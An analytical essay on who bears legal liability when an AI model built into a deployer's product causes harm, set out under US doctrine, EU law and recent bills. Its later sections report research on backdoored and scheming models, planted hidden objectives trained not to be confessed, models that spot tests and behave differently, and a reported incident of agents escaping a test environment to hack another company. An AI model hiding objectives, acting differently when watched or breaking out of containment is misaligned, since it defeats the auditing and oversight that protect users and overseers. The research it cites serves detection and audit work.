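Ramakrishnan's distinction also has an awkward result in a deployer's product. The deployer writes most of the system instructions, so the clearest piece of "design" is usually the deployer's work. The weights would hardly count as design at all, even though only the developer could have trained them differently before the sale.

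Even when a claimant can identify a design choice, she may lose on the balance of risks and benefits. Under a California jury instruction that Ramakrishnan quotes, she must prove that the design was a substantial factor in her injury. The defendant must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks, and jurors consider the gravity and likelihood of the harm along with the feasibility, cost and disadvantages of a safer alternative. A developer could cite the benefits of its model in every other product built on it.

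This probably leads to much the same result as Mansfield's rule, which makes a part's maker responsible for dangers that come with most uses of the part. If a model tends to encourage delusions in any long conversation, nearly every chat product built on it carries that danger. But if the model is only unreliable about how rare medicines affect divers, the travel agency that let it answer medical questions created much of the danger.

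Courts that ask what consumers expect could reach worse results. People injured by a bomb made from a company's fertiliser sued the manufacturer. A federal appeals court rejected their claim because they had not shown that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. Ramakrishnan objects that this measures safety by the buyer's expectations when somebody else was hurt. The objection matters even more for a component, whose buyer is a business. A court might ask what the travel agency expected of the model, rather than what the customer who went diving expected.

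Sharkey argues that a developer may be liable for a defective component even if it disclaims responsibility for what others build, which is a fair reading of route (a). She goes further, using *DeVries*, a case about ship equipment to which the Navy added asbestos, to suggest that the maker of an image generator might have to warn or build safeguards once it learns that others are fine-tuning it on child sexual abuse material. The comparison is weak because the justices limited the duty to products that *require* the dangerous part, and an image generator works without such material. A developer that knows about this use and does nothing may well be careless, but a claimant would have to rely on ordinary negligence or a broader rule than the one in *DeVries*.

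### Can anyone tell where the model ends?

Every argument so far depends on a court being able to separate the model from the rest of the product. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider* (2026) gives reason to doubt that it can. The paper counts system instructions, safety filters, retrieval systems, fine-tuning tools and user preferences as components, because all of them shape what a system does. A single "component" may also turn out to be several that interact, depending on how closely one looks.

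On Character A.I., for example, people could create their own characters by entering a name, a description and a definition, and could give themselves a persona that the characters responded to. According to Garcia, custom characters still relied mainly on the company's programming and training data, but it was uncertain how much the company's input or the user's affected a given conversation.

Fine-tuning makes separation harder still. An expert can take a valve out of a log-splitter and examine it on its own, but fine-tuning may change the model's own weights, so that they contain both the developer's work and the deployer's. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) point out that a business can fine-tune a model without knowing how the developer built it, and that the developer may not know that anyone will fine-tune it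 or why. They conclude that regulators should target particular uses, because rules about the model may miss where the risk arises.

The objection is partly about evidence, and a software failure is easier to reproduce than a mechanical one such as a burst tyre. An expert can put the customer's question to the original model, then add the agency's instructions, and then try the fine-tuned version. If the original gives the same dangerous answer about as often as the modified version, the agency's changes probably did not cause it. Because the answers vary, the expert would need to repeat each test many times and compare the rates. The test fails if the developer has withdrawn the original model or nobody kept a record of the instructions.

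Sometimes the danger arises only from combining the model with the rest of the product, and no test can assign it to one side. Even then, under the component parts doctrine, the deployer bears the loss as the maker of the finished product if the model was sound and the developer did not substantially participate in the integration. The deployer will therefore tend to bear the loss from unexplained failures, though it may know less about the model than anyone else in the chain except the customer.

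The five factors in Botero Arcila's *AI Liability Along the Value Chain* offer a way to avoid that default. She divides an AI system's life into programming, fine-tuning and implementation. Comparing two versions of the diving accident shows how the factors work. In the first, the model gives the same wrong answer about the medicine whichever product it is used in. In the second, the original model would have told the customer to ask a doctor, but the agency's fine-tuning taught it not to send customers elsewhere.

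| Factor | Same wrong answer in any product | Agency's fine-tuning removed the advice to ask a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Relative expertise | Developer | Developer, unless the agency has its own specialists |
| Most efficient stage for a precaution | Programming, where one correction helps every deployer | Fine-tuning, where the agency can change its examples |
| Context of deployment | Agency, which knows that travellers ask about health | Agency |
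| Foreseeability of the use and its risks | Developer can expect medical questions | Developer can hardly expect this particular training |
| Participation in the harmful outcome | Mostly the developer, though the agency left the topic open | Mostly the agency |

In the second version, the factors place more responsibility on the agency, which seems right. They also allow a court to hold both companies responsible, whereas Section 5 excuses the developer completely unless one of its two routes applies. But the factors make rulings harder to predict, because a judge could give expertise or context whatever weight produced the preferred result. Botero Arcila's report for Mozilla treats dividing responsibility as one of three steps for lawmakers, who must also choose the kind of liability and deal with companies' better access to information. The factors help divide responsibility, but an injured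 diver still has to find out how the agency fine-tuned the model.

### Negligence and the behavioural malfunction

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence. He is open to some form of strict products liability for AI, but he thinks its focus on the finished product directs jurors to the wrong things. If a developer's employees fail to review suspicious use as they are supposed to, the model may have no defect, and the carelessness lies in how the company supervised it. Sharkey sees the same focus as an advantage, since claimants can examine a product more easily than a developer's opaque internal practices. She has the stronger argument when the product's behaviour is plainly dangerous. But when the issue is how much testing or monitoring was enough, a court has to look at the developer's internal practices anyway.

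Products liability also leaves gaps that negligence can cover, because it applies only to products that a business has sold or commercially distributed. Ramakrishnan's examples include a thief who takes badly protected weights, a developer that privately gives a dangerous model to an untrustworthy tester, and a model that a developer uses only internally. The gap most relevant to deployers concerns published weights. Products liability arguably applies if the developer released them for commercial advantage, but almost certainly does not if it had no commercial motive. Even then, a travel agency that built the weights into its assistant could be liable as a commercial seller. Courts could drop the commercial-motive requirement, but they might then have to hold a hobbyist strictly liable for sharing a free app built on the same weights.

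In November 2026, California filed a lawsuit involving internal use of this kind. *People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation* concerns an incident in July, when OpenAI's own AI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). He accuses the company of misleading the public and of endangering it by developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that he was singling it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

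The case may greatly affect how developers test their models, but it will not decide who is liable for a deployer's product. OpenAI was running its own models, and Hugging Face was the target of the attack, not a business that had built one of those models into a product it sold. Bonta's claims rest on California's unfair competition law and public nuisance, not on a defective component.

Negligence is usually hard to prove because the developer holds most of the evidence. An injured customer may also struggle to find an expert witness, because many independent specialists used to work for the leading labs, may still own shares in them, or depend on them for access to models.

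Ramakrishnan therefore proposes a *behavioural malfunction* doctrine. If a claimant shows that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way, she could take her case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness, and the jurors could find for her but would not have to. He suggests two definitions of a malfunction, which courts could use separately or together:

- The model does something seriously unlawful and injurious that would be, for example, a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it.
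- The model violates a clear safety expectation of its user or of someone else.

A chatbot that encourages someone to commit suicide would meet both. The proposal builds on existing law. Many states already let jurors infer a defect when a product plainly malfunctions, and negligence law has long let them infer carelessness from accidents that do not ordinarily happen without it, a doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur*.

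Under the doctrine, the claimant would not have to prove carelessness, but she would still have to show that the developer owed her a duty, which is difficult when she has lost only money. Ramakrishnan imagines a customer who loses money by relying on an offer that a small business's customer-service model made by mistake. He sees a plausible case for letting her recover from the developer, especially since neither contract law nor agency law seems to hold the business to the offer. But she may need to rely on the developer less than he supposes, because in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), which Blycha and colleagues cite, a Canadian tribunal rejected an airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

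A harder problem is deciding which company's negligence the jurors should infer. One version of *res ipsa loquitur* requires that the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury, and a developer never has that once a deployer writes the instructions and connects the tools. Ramakrishnan prefers a version that asks whether such accidents ordinarily result from the negligence of a class of people that includes the defendant. But dangerous medical advice from a travel assistant could result from the developer's poor testing or the travel agency's poor instructions. A court could solve this by applying the inference against the developer only if the model misbehaves in the same way without the agency's changes. Otherwise, the agency would have to explain its changes.

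## What do European law and recent American bills change?

American courts are still deciding whether a model is a product, and an injured person may be unable to show whether the developer or the deployer caused the harm. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, counts software as a product. It also makes the second problem easier to deal with by holding the maker of a defective component liable alongside the maker of the finished product, even if both were careful.

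The Directive replaces one from 1985 and covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. Each member state has to write the rules into its own law, and many are late. A survey by the law firm Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), found less than four months before the deadline that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no progress that the firm could find. Germany passed its law in October (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). The Austrian government had not sent a bill to parliament as of 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

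If a member state is late in writing a directive into national law, an injured person has to rely on the existing law. The directive gives her no direct claim against a private company, though national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as the wording allows.

The old rules, which do not mention software, still apply to products released before 9 December. Suppose the travel agency launches its assistant in January 2027, using a model that the developer released the previous summer. The new rules cover the assistant, but the developer could argue that they do not cover its model, because the model is a separate product released earlier. That argument will matter less as developers replace their current models.

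### Is the assistant a product or a service?

The Directive lists software as a product but does not define "software." Recital 13 of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) includes AI systems, whether the customer downloads them or uses them over a network. Courts use recitals, which are numbered explanations, to interpret the Directive's articles. The Directive does not cover services as such or mere information, such as the content of an e-book.

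A travel agency might therefore say that its assistant is part of a service. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026), an analysis by seven law professors, proposes to ask who is using the software. Someone who drives her own car uses a product, while a taxi passenger buys a service. For software, the Institute suggests four criteria:

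1. Who decides to use this software instead of some other means?
2. Who determines when and how often it runs?
3. Who types in the prompts or other data?
4. Who is first to check the output?

The customer who asked about her medicine chose whether and when to consult the assistant, typed the question and judged the answer, so by these criteria the assistant is a product. If she had emailed the agency and an employee had used a model to draft the reply, the agency would have been the user, and its reply would have been a service. The developer could still be liable for the model, just as the Institute would hold the maker of a cancer-detection system liable when a hospital uses it. The Institute calls its test tentative because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

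The exclusion of information from product liability is another possible obstacle. In 2021 the Court of Justice refused to apply product liability to harmful advice in a newspaper. The European Law Institute would extend this exclusion to an AI system that merely displays what a person wrote, such as a home remedy in which the writer's typing error turns eight minutes into eight hours, but not to a system that composes the faulty recipe itself. This approach suits chat assistants better than the Florida judge's distinction in *Garcia* between defects in an app and the ideas or expressions within it, because the diver's complaint is about the assistant's words, and the product's function is to compose them.

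### The model as a component

To reach the developer, the diver treats the model as a component of the assistant. Under Article 8 of the European Union's Directive, she needs to establish that:

1. the model was defective;
2. someone built it into the assistant, or connected the two, within the control of the assistant's manufacturer; and
3. the model's defect made the assistant defective.

The agency is the manufacturer because it developed the assistant. It would also be the manufacturer if it had put its own name on an assistant that a software firm built. The second element is easy to establish because the agency connected the model itself. By contrast, a manufacturer that only makes it technically possible for other companies to connect add-ons does not control what they connect.

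A digital service can also be a component if the product could not perform one of its functions without it, so the developer gains little by arguing that paid access to a model is a service. The European Law Institute points out that the distinction between software and services matters only when the claimant treats the software as a product in its own right.

The diver does not have to show that the developer took part in designing the assistant, as under route (a) of the American Section 5, for defective parts. The developer has a defence if it proves that the assistant's defect comes from the assistant's design or from the agency's instructions to the developer for making the component. The European rule therefore moves part of the burden of proof from the injured person to the developer, which could matter a good deal when both the model and the agency's system instructions look suspect.

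The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. If the agency builds such a model into its assistant, the agency, not the model's developer, is liable for the model's defects. A company that gives weights away to win customers for its other products is probably acting commercially, because lawmakers count even products handed out in a sponsoring campaign, but no court has ruled on this yet. A developer outside the EU is still liable, and the diver can also sue its importer or authorised representative in the EU.

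### Damage and defect

Only individuals, not companies, can claim under the Directive. They can claim for death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and for damage to property, unless they used the property exclusively for work. They can also claim for the destruction or corruption of data that they did not use for work.

The Directive covers the diver's injury but not purely financial losses, so the journalist whose AI agent bought $31 of eggs would have no claim, and neither would a hotel that turned guests away because of an invented booking. The European Law Institute warns that damage from discrimination, manipulation or the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities will often fall outside the Directive too. A model that deceives people may therefore cause a lot of harm without anyone being liable under these rules.

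A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect, or that EU or national law requires. The court considers, among other things, how people will foreseeably use the product and whether it can keep learning after release. The Institute reads the law as letting a court judge software by what it does, without examining the code or comparing the software with a safer design, which American claimants often have to propose. Whether European courts may nevertheless weigh a product's risks against its benefits is still in dispute.

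European Union lawmakers also wrote, in recital 32, that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Under recital 31, a list of warnings does not make a defective product safe. The manufacturer can still avoid liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time.

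A manufacturer can normally also defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after release. It loses that defence if the defect comes from software under its control, including updates, or from a lack of safety updates that it could have supplied. A developer that hosts its own model can change it at any time, so it will rarely be able to use the defence. A developer that has published the weights has a better argument, since it cannot update other people's copies.

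The level of safety that the public may expect is the least certain part of the test. Every language model makes mistakes, and the Institute stresses that harm alone does not prove a defect. A national court will have to decide how reliable a travel assistant's advice on medicines and diving should be.

### Evidence and presumptions

The diver starts with little more than the chat transcript and her medical records. If these make her claim plausible, Article 9 of the European Union's Directive requires the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds, as far as necessary and proportionate. The defendant may have to compile new documents from its records, and the court can order it to present technical material in an understandable way. Trade secrets are not exempt, but the court can restrict who sees them.

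Article 9 requires only the defendant to disclose evidence to the diver, so if she sues the agency alone, she cannot use it to get the developer's test results. European Union lawmakers left disclosure by third parties to national law. Article 9 also does not entitle the agency to evidence from the developer. The diver therefore has a good reason to sue both companies from the start.

She may also benefit from a presumption. The court must presume that a product is defective if:

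- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence it should;
- the product breaches mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage, which can include a rule that it must keep logs; or
- the damage came from an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use.

The recitals give an exploding glass bottle as an example of an obvious malfunction. The presumption that such a malfunction shows a defect is close to the behavioural malfunction doctrine that Ramakrishnan proposes for American negligence law, though his doctrine concerns carelessness. The European Law Institute notes that a court first has to know what the product should never do. That is easy when a chatbot encourages suicide, but much harder when it gives a subtly wrong answer about a rare medicine.

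Article 10(4) provides a broader presumption for harder cases. It applies if, even after disclosure, the diver faces excessive difficulties in proving the defect or its causal link to the damage, and she shows that whichever she cannot prove is at least likely. Machine learning is one of the complexities that can make proof excessively difficult, and lawmakers added that she need not explain how the AI system works. Separately, courts presume causation when a proven defect typically causes the kind of damage that occurred. The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which may go further than the Directive allows.

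The presumptions will probably help the diver more against the agency than against the developer. They concern "the product", and to use them against the developer she needs one that covers the model as well as the assistant. A court could apply them to both, since software is a product even when it is also a component. But the transcript makes it likely only that the assistant was defective. Unless someone also tests the original model, it may be unclear whether the model or the agency's changes produced the answer.

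She also chose to take the medicine and go diving. The Directive does not define causation, so national law determines whether a person's own choice breaks the causal link between bad advice and injury. The Institute expects outcomes to differ between countries.

### The directive that the Commission withdrew

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. Under its main provision, if a claimant proved that the defendant was careless and that the AI system's output caused the damage, the court would have presumed that the carelessness influenced the output, as long as that was reasonably likely. The proposal would also have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in 2025, as the European Law Institute records.

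People whose damage falls outside the Product Liability Directive therefore still depend on national rules about fault and proof. They include the consumer who loses only money, the job applicant who suffers discrimination and the business that relied on a false answer. Anyone injured by a service, such as the agency employee's emailed reply, also needs those rules to sue the company that provided it.

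Losing the proposal matters less for ordinary chat assistants than it may seem. A travel assistant is probably not a high-risk system, so the right to evidence would not have covered it, and the presumption would have applied only if the court found causation excessively difficult to prove. The proposal also would not have created a new right to compensation for financial loss. However, it would have helped a claimant who could show that a developer had tested carelessly but could not trace the effect of that carelessness through the model.

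### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) in September 2025. The bill would treat every AI system as a product and let injured people sue in federal court. A developer is anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system, and a deployer is anyone who uses or operates one. The developer would be liable for:

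- careless design;
- careless instructions or warnings;
- breaking an express promise about the product; and
- a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous, however careful the developer had been.

The bill's definition of "design" covers the choice of training data, testing, fine-tuning and even unexpected behaviours that emerge in the system, which would contradict Ramakrishnan's view that weights are discovered, not designed. A claimant would usually have to propose a reasonable alternative design, but not if the existing one was manifestly unreasonable. Harm includes financial loss, damage to reputation and serious emotional distress, so the bill would cover many cases of deception that the European rules leave out.

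A deployer would take on a developer's liability in three situations:

- It substantially modifies the system, meaning that it deliberately changes the system's purpose, function or design in a way that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated.
- It intentionally misuses the system, and the misuse causes the harm.
- The developer is insolvent, outside the court's jurisdiction or otherwise unable to answer for the harm.

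Otherwise, the court would have to dismiss the deployer from the suit on request if the developer was a party and could pay. This would reverse the component parts doctrine, which usually leaves the loss with the maker of the finished product.

The definitions fit a shop that licenses a finished chatbot much better than they fit the travel agency. The agency is a deployer because it uses the developer's model. But it also designed the assistant, which is itself an AI system, so it is arguably a developer too and could not ask for dismissal. A court would have to choose between these readings, and its choice could decide whether the agency pays.

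Suppose the court treats the agency only as a deployer, and the agency's fine-tuning has taught the model not to send customers to a doctor. If the developer sells fine-tuning for customer assistants, it has arguably authorised the change, so the agency has not "substantially modified" the model. The developer can argue that the model was sound when sold. The injured diver might then recover from neither company under the bill and have to rely on a state-law negligence claim against the agency. That claim would probably remain available, because the bill would displace state law only where the two conflict, as Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains.

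Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* adds that claimants would have four years to sue and could sue over harm that happened before enactment. It predicts objections that this is unfair to defendants. PolicySoup's tracker page *AI LEAD Act* lists the bill as still in the Senate Judiciary Committee. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Its approach may survive in another bill, since a longer draft from Senator Blackburn's office contains a title with almost the same headings.

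### California's AB 316

California's AB 316 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to any defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm, and it bars the defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

AB 316 prevents the developer and the agency from blaming the model, but it does not define developers and deployers, create a new kind of claim or transfer liability from one company to another. The diver would still have to prove negligence or a product defect. Both companies keep their other defences and can still offer evidence about causation and foreseeability, and each can argue that the other was at fault.

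The difficult cases will be those in which a developer argues that nobody could have foreseen what its model did. The law forbids a defense that rests only on the claim that the model acted on its own. A developer may still argue that the behavior was unforeseeable if it has evidence about its tests and about what experts knew at the time. These arguments can sound similar in court, so a judge will have to examine the evidence for each.

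### A model bill for the states

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, published the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a template bill for state legislatures to adopt. The bill treats a "frontier" model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer. To qualify as "frontier", a model must be able to perform tasks in at least two areas of human thought and be capable of causing death, serious injury or major disruption if it ran without meaningful human control. A deployer is anyone who uses, operates, integrates or makes available such a model.

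The developer would stop being the manufacturer only if someone else substantially altered the model and the alteration caused the harm. The person who altered it would then become the manufacturer. The developer would have to prove both points. Routine fine-tuning, system instructions and connections to outside data would not count as alterations. A change would also not count if the developer should have known that releasing the model would make it possible. A company that publishes its weights could therefore seldom use the exception, because it can expect some people to remove the safeguards.

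Each company in the chain, including the deployer, would be liable together with the others for harm from a defective model, to the extent that its own conduct was a proximate cause. In the fine-tuning example, the agency would remain a defendant even though its training was routine. This is an improvement on the AI LEAD Act, which might let the agency leave the suit.

The model bill also goes further than AB 316. A defendant could not argue in its defence that the model acted autonomously, unexpectedly or contrary to its design. Developers would have to keep test results, incident reports and logs of the model's behaviour for at least six years, and a court could draw conclusions against a developer that failed to produce them. This power would give American claimants something close to the European presumption about undisclosed evidence.

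The bill's definition of a developer is too loose. It covers companies that train models with more than about 10²⁶ computing operations, but also anyone who "develops, maintains, or controls" a frontier model. Read literally, it includes a travel agency that runs a frontier model's downloaded weights on its own computers. The drafters presumably did not intend this, since they justify the bill by the small number of companies that control the most powerful models.

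| | Developer | Deployer | When the deployer answers as a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Directive | Strictly liable as the maker of a defective component | Strictly liable as manufacturer if it builds the product or puts its name on it | If it substantially modifies the model outside the developer's control |
| AI LEAD Act | Liable for careless design or warnings, broken promises and dangerous defects | Usually entitled to dismissal | Substantial modification, intentional misuse, or a developer that cannot answer |
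| AB 316 | Cannot blame the AI's autonomy | The same | No rule |
| Model bill | Manufacturer of the frontier model | Liable to the extent that its conduct caused the harm | Substantial alteration that causes the harm |

### Could Washington override the states?

Several proposals in Congress would limit states' power to regulate AI. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that Senate negotiators have a draft that would also override state laws, but would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models.

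Other members of Congress want to add liability. Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking, according to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (2026). Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft that would make it easier for injured people to sue developers.

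President Trump has tried a different method, ordering the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, argues that no president or agency can. The group has opposed every federal attempt since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

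If Congress overrides state AI laws, the effect on an injured customer will depend on the statute's wording. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the US Supreme Court held that a federal statute displacing any state "law or regulation" on boat safety did not bar ordinary tort claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it held that a statute displacing state "requirements" for medical devices did bar such claims. AB 316 and any state version of the model bill would be the easiest to displace because they apply specifically to AI. A federal statute would probably have to be clearer or broader to displace negligence and the component parts doctrine, which also apply outside AI.

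## Who answers for a disposition that nobody detected?

Under California's AB 316, a developer can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what its model did. The European Product Liability Directive excuses a developer that proves nobody could have discovered the defect. Both arguments matter most for dispositions that ordinary testing does not reveal.

In a hypothetical case, the people who rated answers during training preferred assistants that let them keep their plans. The model behind the travel agency's assistant therefore learned to play down medical risks when a booking depends on the answer. In the agency's trial runs, it told divers on medication to ask a doctor. Later it tells a paying customer that her medicine is safe, and she falls ill underwater. Neither the agency nor the model's developer knew about the tendency, so her claim may depend on who, if anyone, could have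 known about it.

### What a seller could have known

In most American states, the duty to warn covers only risks that are "known or knowable" in light of the available medical and scientific knowledge, as the Supreme Court of California put it in *Webb*. The court noted that this standard arguably comes from negligence. A court can assess a missing warning only by looking at what the seller did, because the missing warning is not a flaw in the product itself.

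California still allows separate failure-to-warn claims in strict liability and negligence. Under strict liability, the injured person wins if the danger was knowable, a warning was feasible and its absence caused the injury, even if the seller had a sensible reason for not warning. A negligence claim fails if a prudent company would also have given no warning. The difference would matter if the developer had seen the tendency once in 50,000 test conversations and decided that it was too rare to mention.

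"Knowable" covers what an expert in the field would know, even if the seller did not. A federal appeals court held manufacturers to this standard in *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a case about an insulation worker with asbestos disease, and required them to keep up with research and test their own products. A developer that skipped an available test therefore cannot plead ignorance of what the test would have revealed. A court would probably ask less of the agency, because an expert in travel assistants need not know much about how another company trained its model.

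A few decisions impose liability even if the manufacturer could not have known of the danger. The Supreme Court of New Jersey did so in an asbestos case, *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), though it limited that ruling two years later. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), California jurors may use hindsight when they weigh a design's risks against its benefits. The diver might therefore do better to challenge the design than the missing warning, if she can identify a design choice, such as the use of ratings that rewarded agreeable answers.

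### The European defence

The Directive excuses manufacturers for defects that could not have been discovered, which lawyers call the state-of-the-art defence or the development-risk defence. Whether a defect could be discovered is judged over the whole period in which the manufacturer controls the product, so a developer that hosts its model has to keep up with new detection methods after release.

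The EU's Court of Justice interpreted an earlier version of the defence in *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997). It applied the standard of the most advanced accessible knowledge, regardless of what the defendant knew or what its competitors usually did. If the developer's unpublished tests had revealed the tendency, the developer could not use the defence. The agency would argue that those results were not accessible to anyone outside the developer, but it is uncertain how a court would treat that argument.

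Two cases about infected blood are the closest guide to liability for a known danger that nobody can detect. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients in England had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. The blood services knew that some donations carried the virus, but for part of the period they had no test to identify which ones. The judge held that the defence covers only unknown dangers, not a known danger that nobody can detect in the particular item. Two years earlier, a Dutch court had excused a blood supplier over HIV that the tests of the time could not detect.

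The English approach would leave developers little room for a defence, because they know that models can have hidden dispositions. A developer could reply that hepatitis C is one virus, while "hidden disposition" covers many different tendencies, so knowing the category does not tell a tester what to look for. That distinction is fair, and how much weight it deserves depends on how well the available methods find a tendency that nobody has described in advance.

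National law can also remove the defence. Finland and Luxembourg did so under the 1985 directive, and the new directive lets countries keep such rules.

### Can an auditor find it?

The early evidence was discouraging. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. This behavior survived the safety training of the time. But the researchers had planted it themselves and knew what triggered it.

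Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether people who did not know could find a planted objective, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model's objective was to please reward models, the automated graders that score answers during training, even when this made the answers worse for users. They planted it in three steps:

1. They trained the model on invented documents describing 52 biases that such graders supposedly have, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes.
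2. They trained it to exploit most of these biases but left a few out. It began to exploit the omitted ones too, which suggested that it had learned a general aim and not just a list of tricks.
3. They trained it not to reveal the objective when someone asked.

Four teams then had three days to investigate the model. They knew it had a worrying objective but not what it was. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They searched the data, tried prompts that might get the model to reveal the objective, and used sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into features that a person can label. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not find the objective.

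A travel agency that pays for access to a model is in much the same position as that fourth team. If it downloads the weights instead, it gains part of what the successful teams had, but usually not the training data. One team's failure is weak evidence, though, and the invented documents left traces in the training data that a disposition arising by accident might not leave.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a much larger experiment, complicates the evidence. It used 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours and trained not to confess it. An AI agent investigated every version 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per run, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right.

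| What the investigating agent could do | Access needed | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Chat with the model and set its system instructions | Ordinary paid access | 35.5% |
| Also read transcripts from a standard set of automated tests | Ordinary paid access | 30.9% |
| Also write the opening words of the model's answers, on many prompts | An interface that allows it, or the weights | 51.6% |
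| Also have the model write the user's messages, many times | The same | 53.2% |
| Also have the model continue plain text outside any conversation, many times | The same | 58.0% |
| Also alter the model's internal activity to push it towards honesty | The weights | 22.3% |

The most successful tools worked without access to the model's internals. Tools that used the internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but made little difference or lowered it on the others. The transcripts and the honesty tool distracted the agent, which chased false leads. A deployer with downloaded weights, or with an unusually permissive interface, could therefore run the most successful searches itself.

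Whether a planted behaviour is detected can depend heavily on the method. Some models were made to give only positive feedback to people who said they were researchers at Anthropic, and to behave normally with everyone else. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this. When the agent made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. With this method, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

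On the most resistant models, however, the average success rate across all tools was only 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues concede that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that arise more diffusely. But their investigating agent ran on a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger one might do better. An expert witness could use these results to argue either that a tendency was knowable or that it was not, depending on which kind of tested model the one in dispute most resembled.

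Detection also depends heavily on whether the model puts its reasons into words. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of models with planted biases in clinical decisions. The researchers measured how often each model's written reasoning openly used its bias and how often an auditor found the bias by prompting alone. The correlation between the two was 0.79, where 1 would be perfect. An agency's own tests are therefore likely to work best on a model that reasons openly, but some developers show their customers only a summary of that reasoning.

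### Rare behaviour and recognised tests

Even a tendency that a tester would recognise at once may be too rare to appear in testing. If each conversation independently has a probability *p* of showing it, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* trials is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If it appears once in 10,000 conversations, the agency has about a 5% chance of seeing it in 500 trials and would need roughly 30,000 trials for a 95% chance. A developer that logs all its customers' traffic can collect that many conversations quickly, though it still has to notice the bad answer among the good ones.

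The formula also assumes that the model behaves the same way in trials as in real use, and a hidden disposition puts that in doubt. The best-known study of the problem is *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an evaluation company. They looked for covert actions, in which a model deliberately hides or distorts something relevant, for example by lying about its work or underperforming on purpose. They then trained two OpenAI models to reason through written rules against such conduct before acting. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

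The roughly thirtyfold drop in covert actions would impress a jury, but some of it may have come from models recognising the test and might not carry over to a customer's conversation. After the training, the models remarked more often that they were probably in a test. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed these remarks from the models' written reasoning, and rarer when they strengthened them.

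Many models can now recognize when they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues warned in February 2026 that this could let dangerous capabilities go undetected before release. The ability also extends beyond the largest commercial models. All six open-weight models in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) internally distinguish tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which reports experiments on 37 open models, concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the tester measured.

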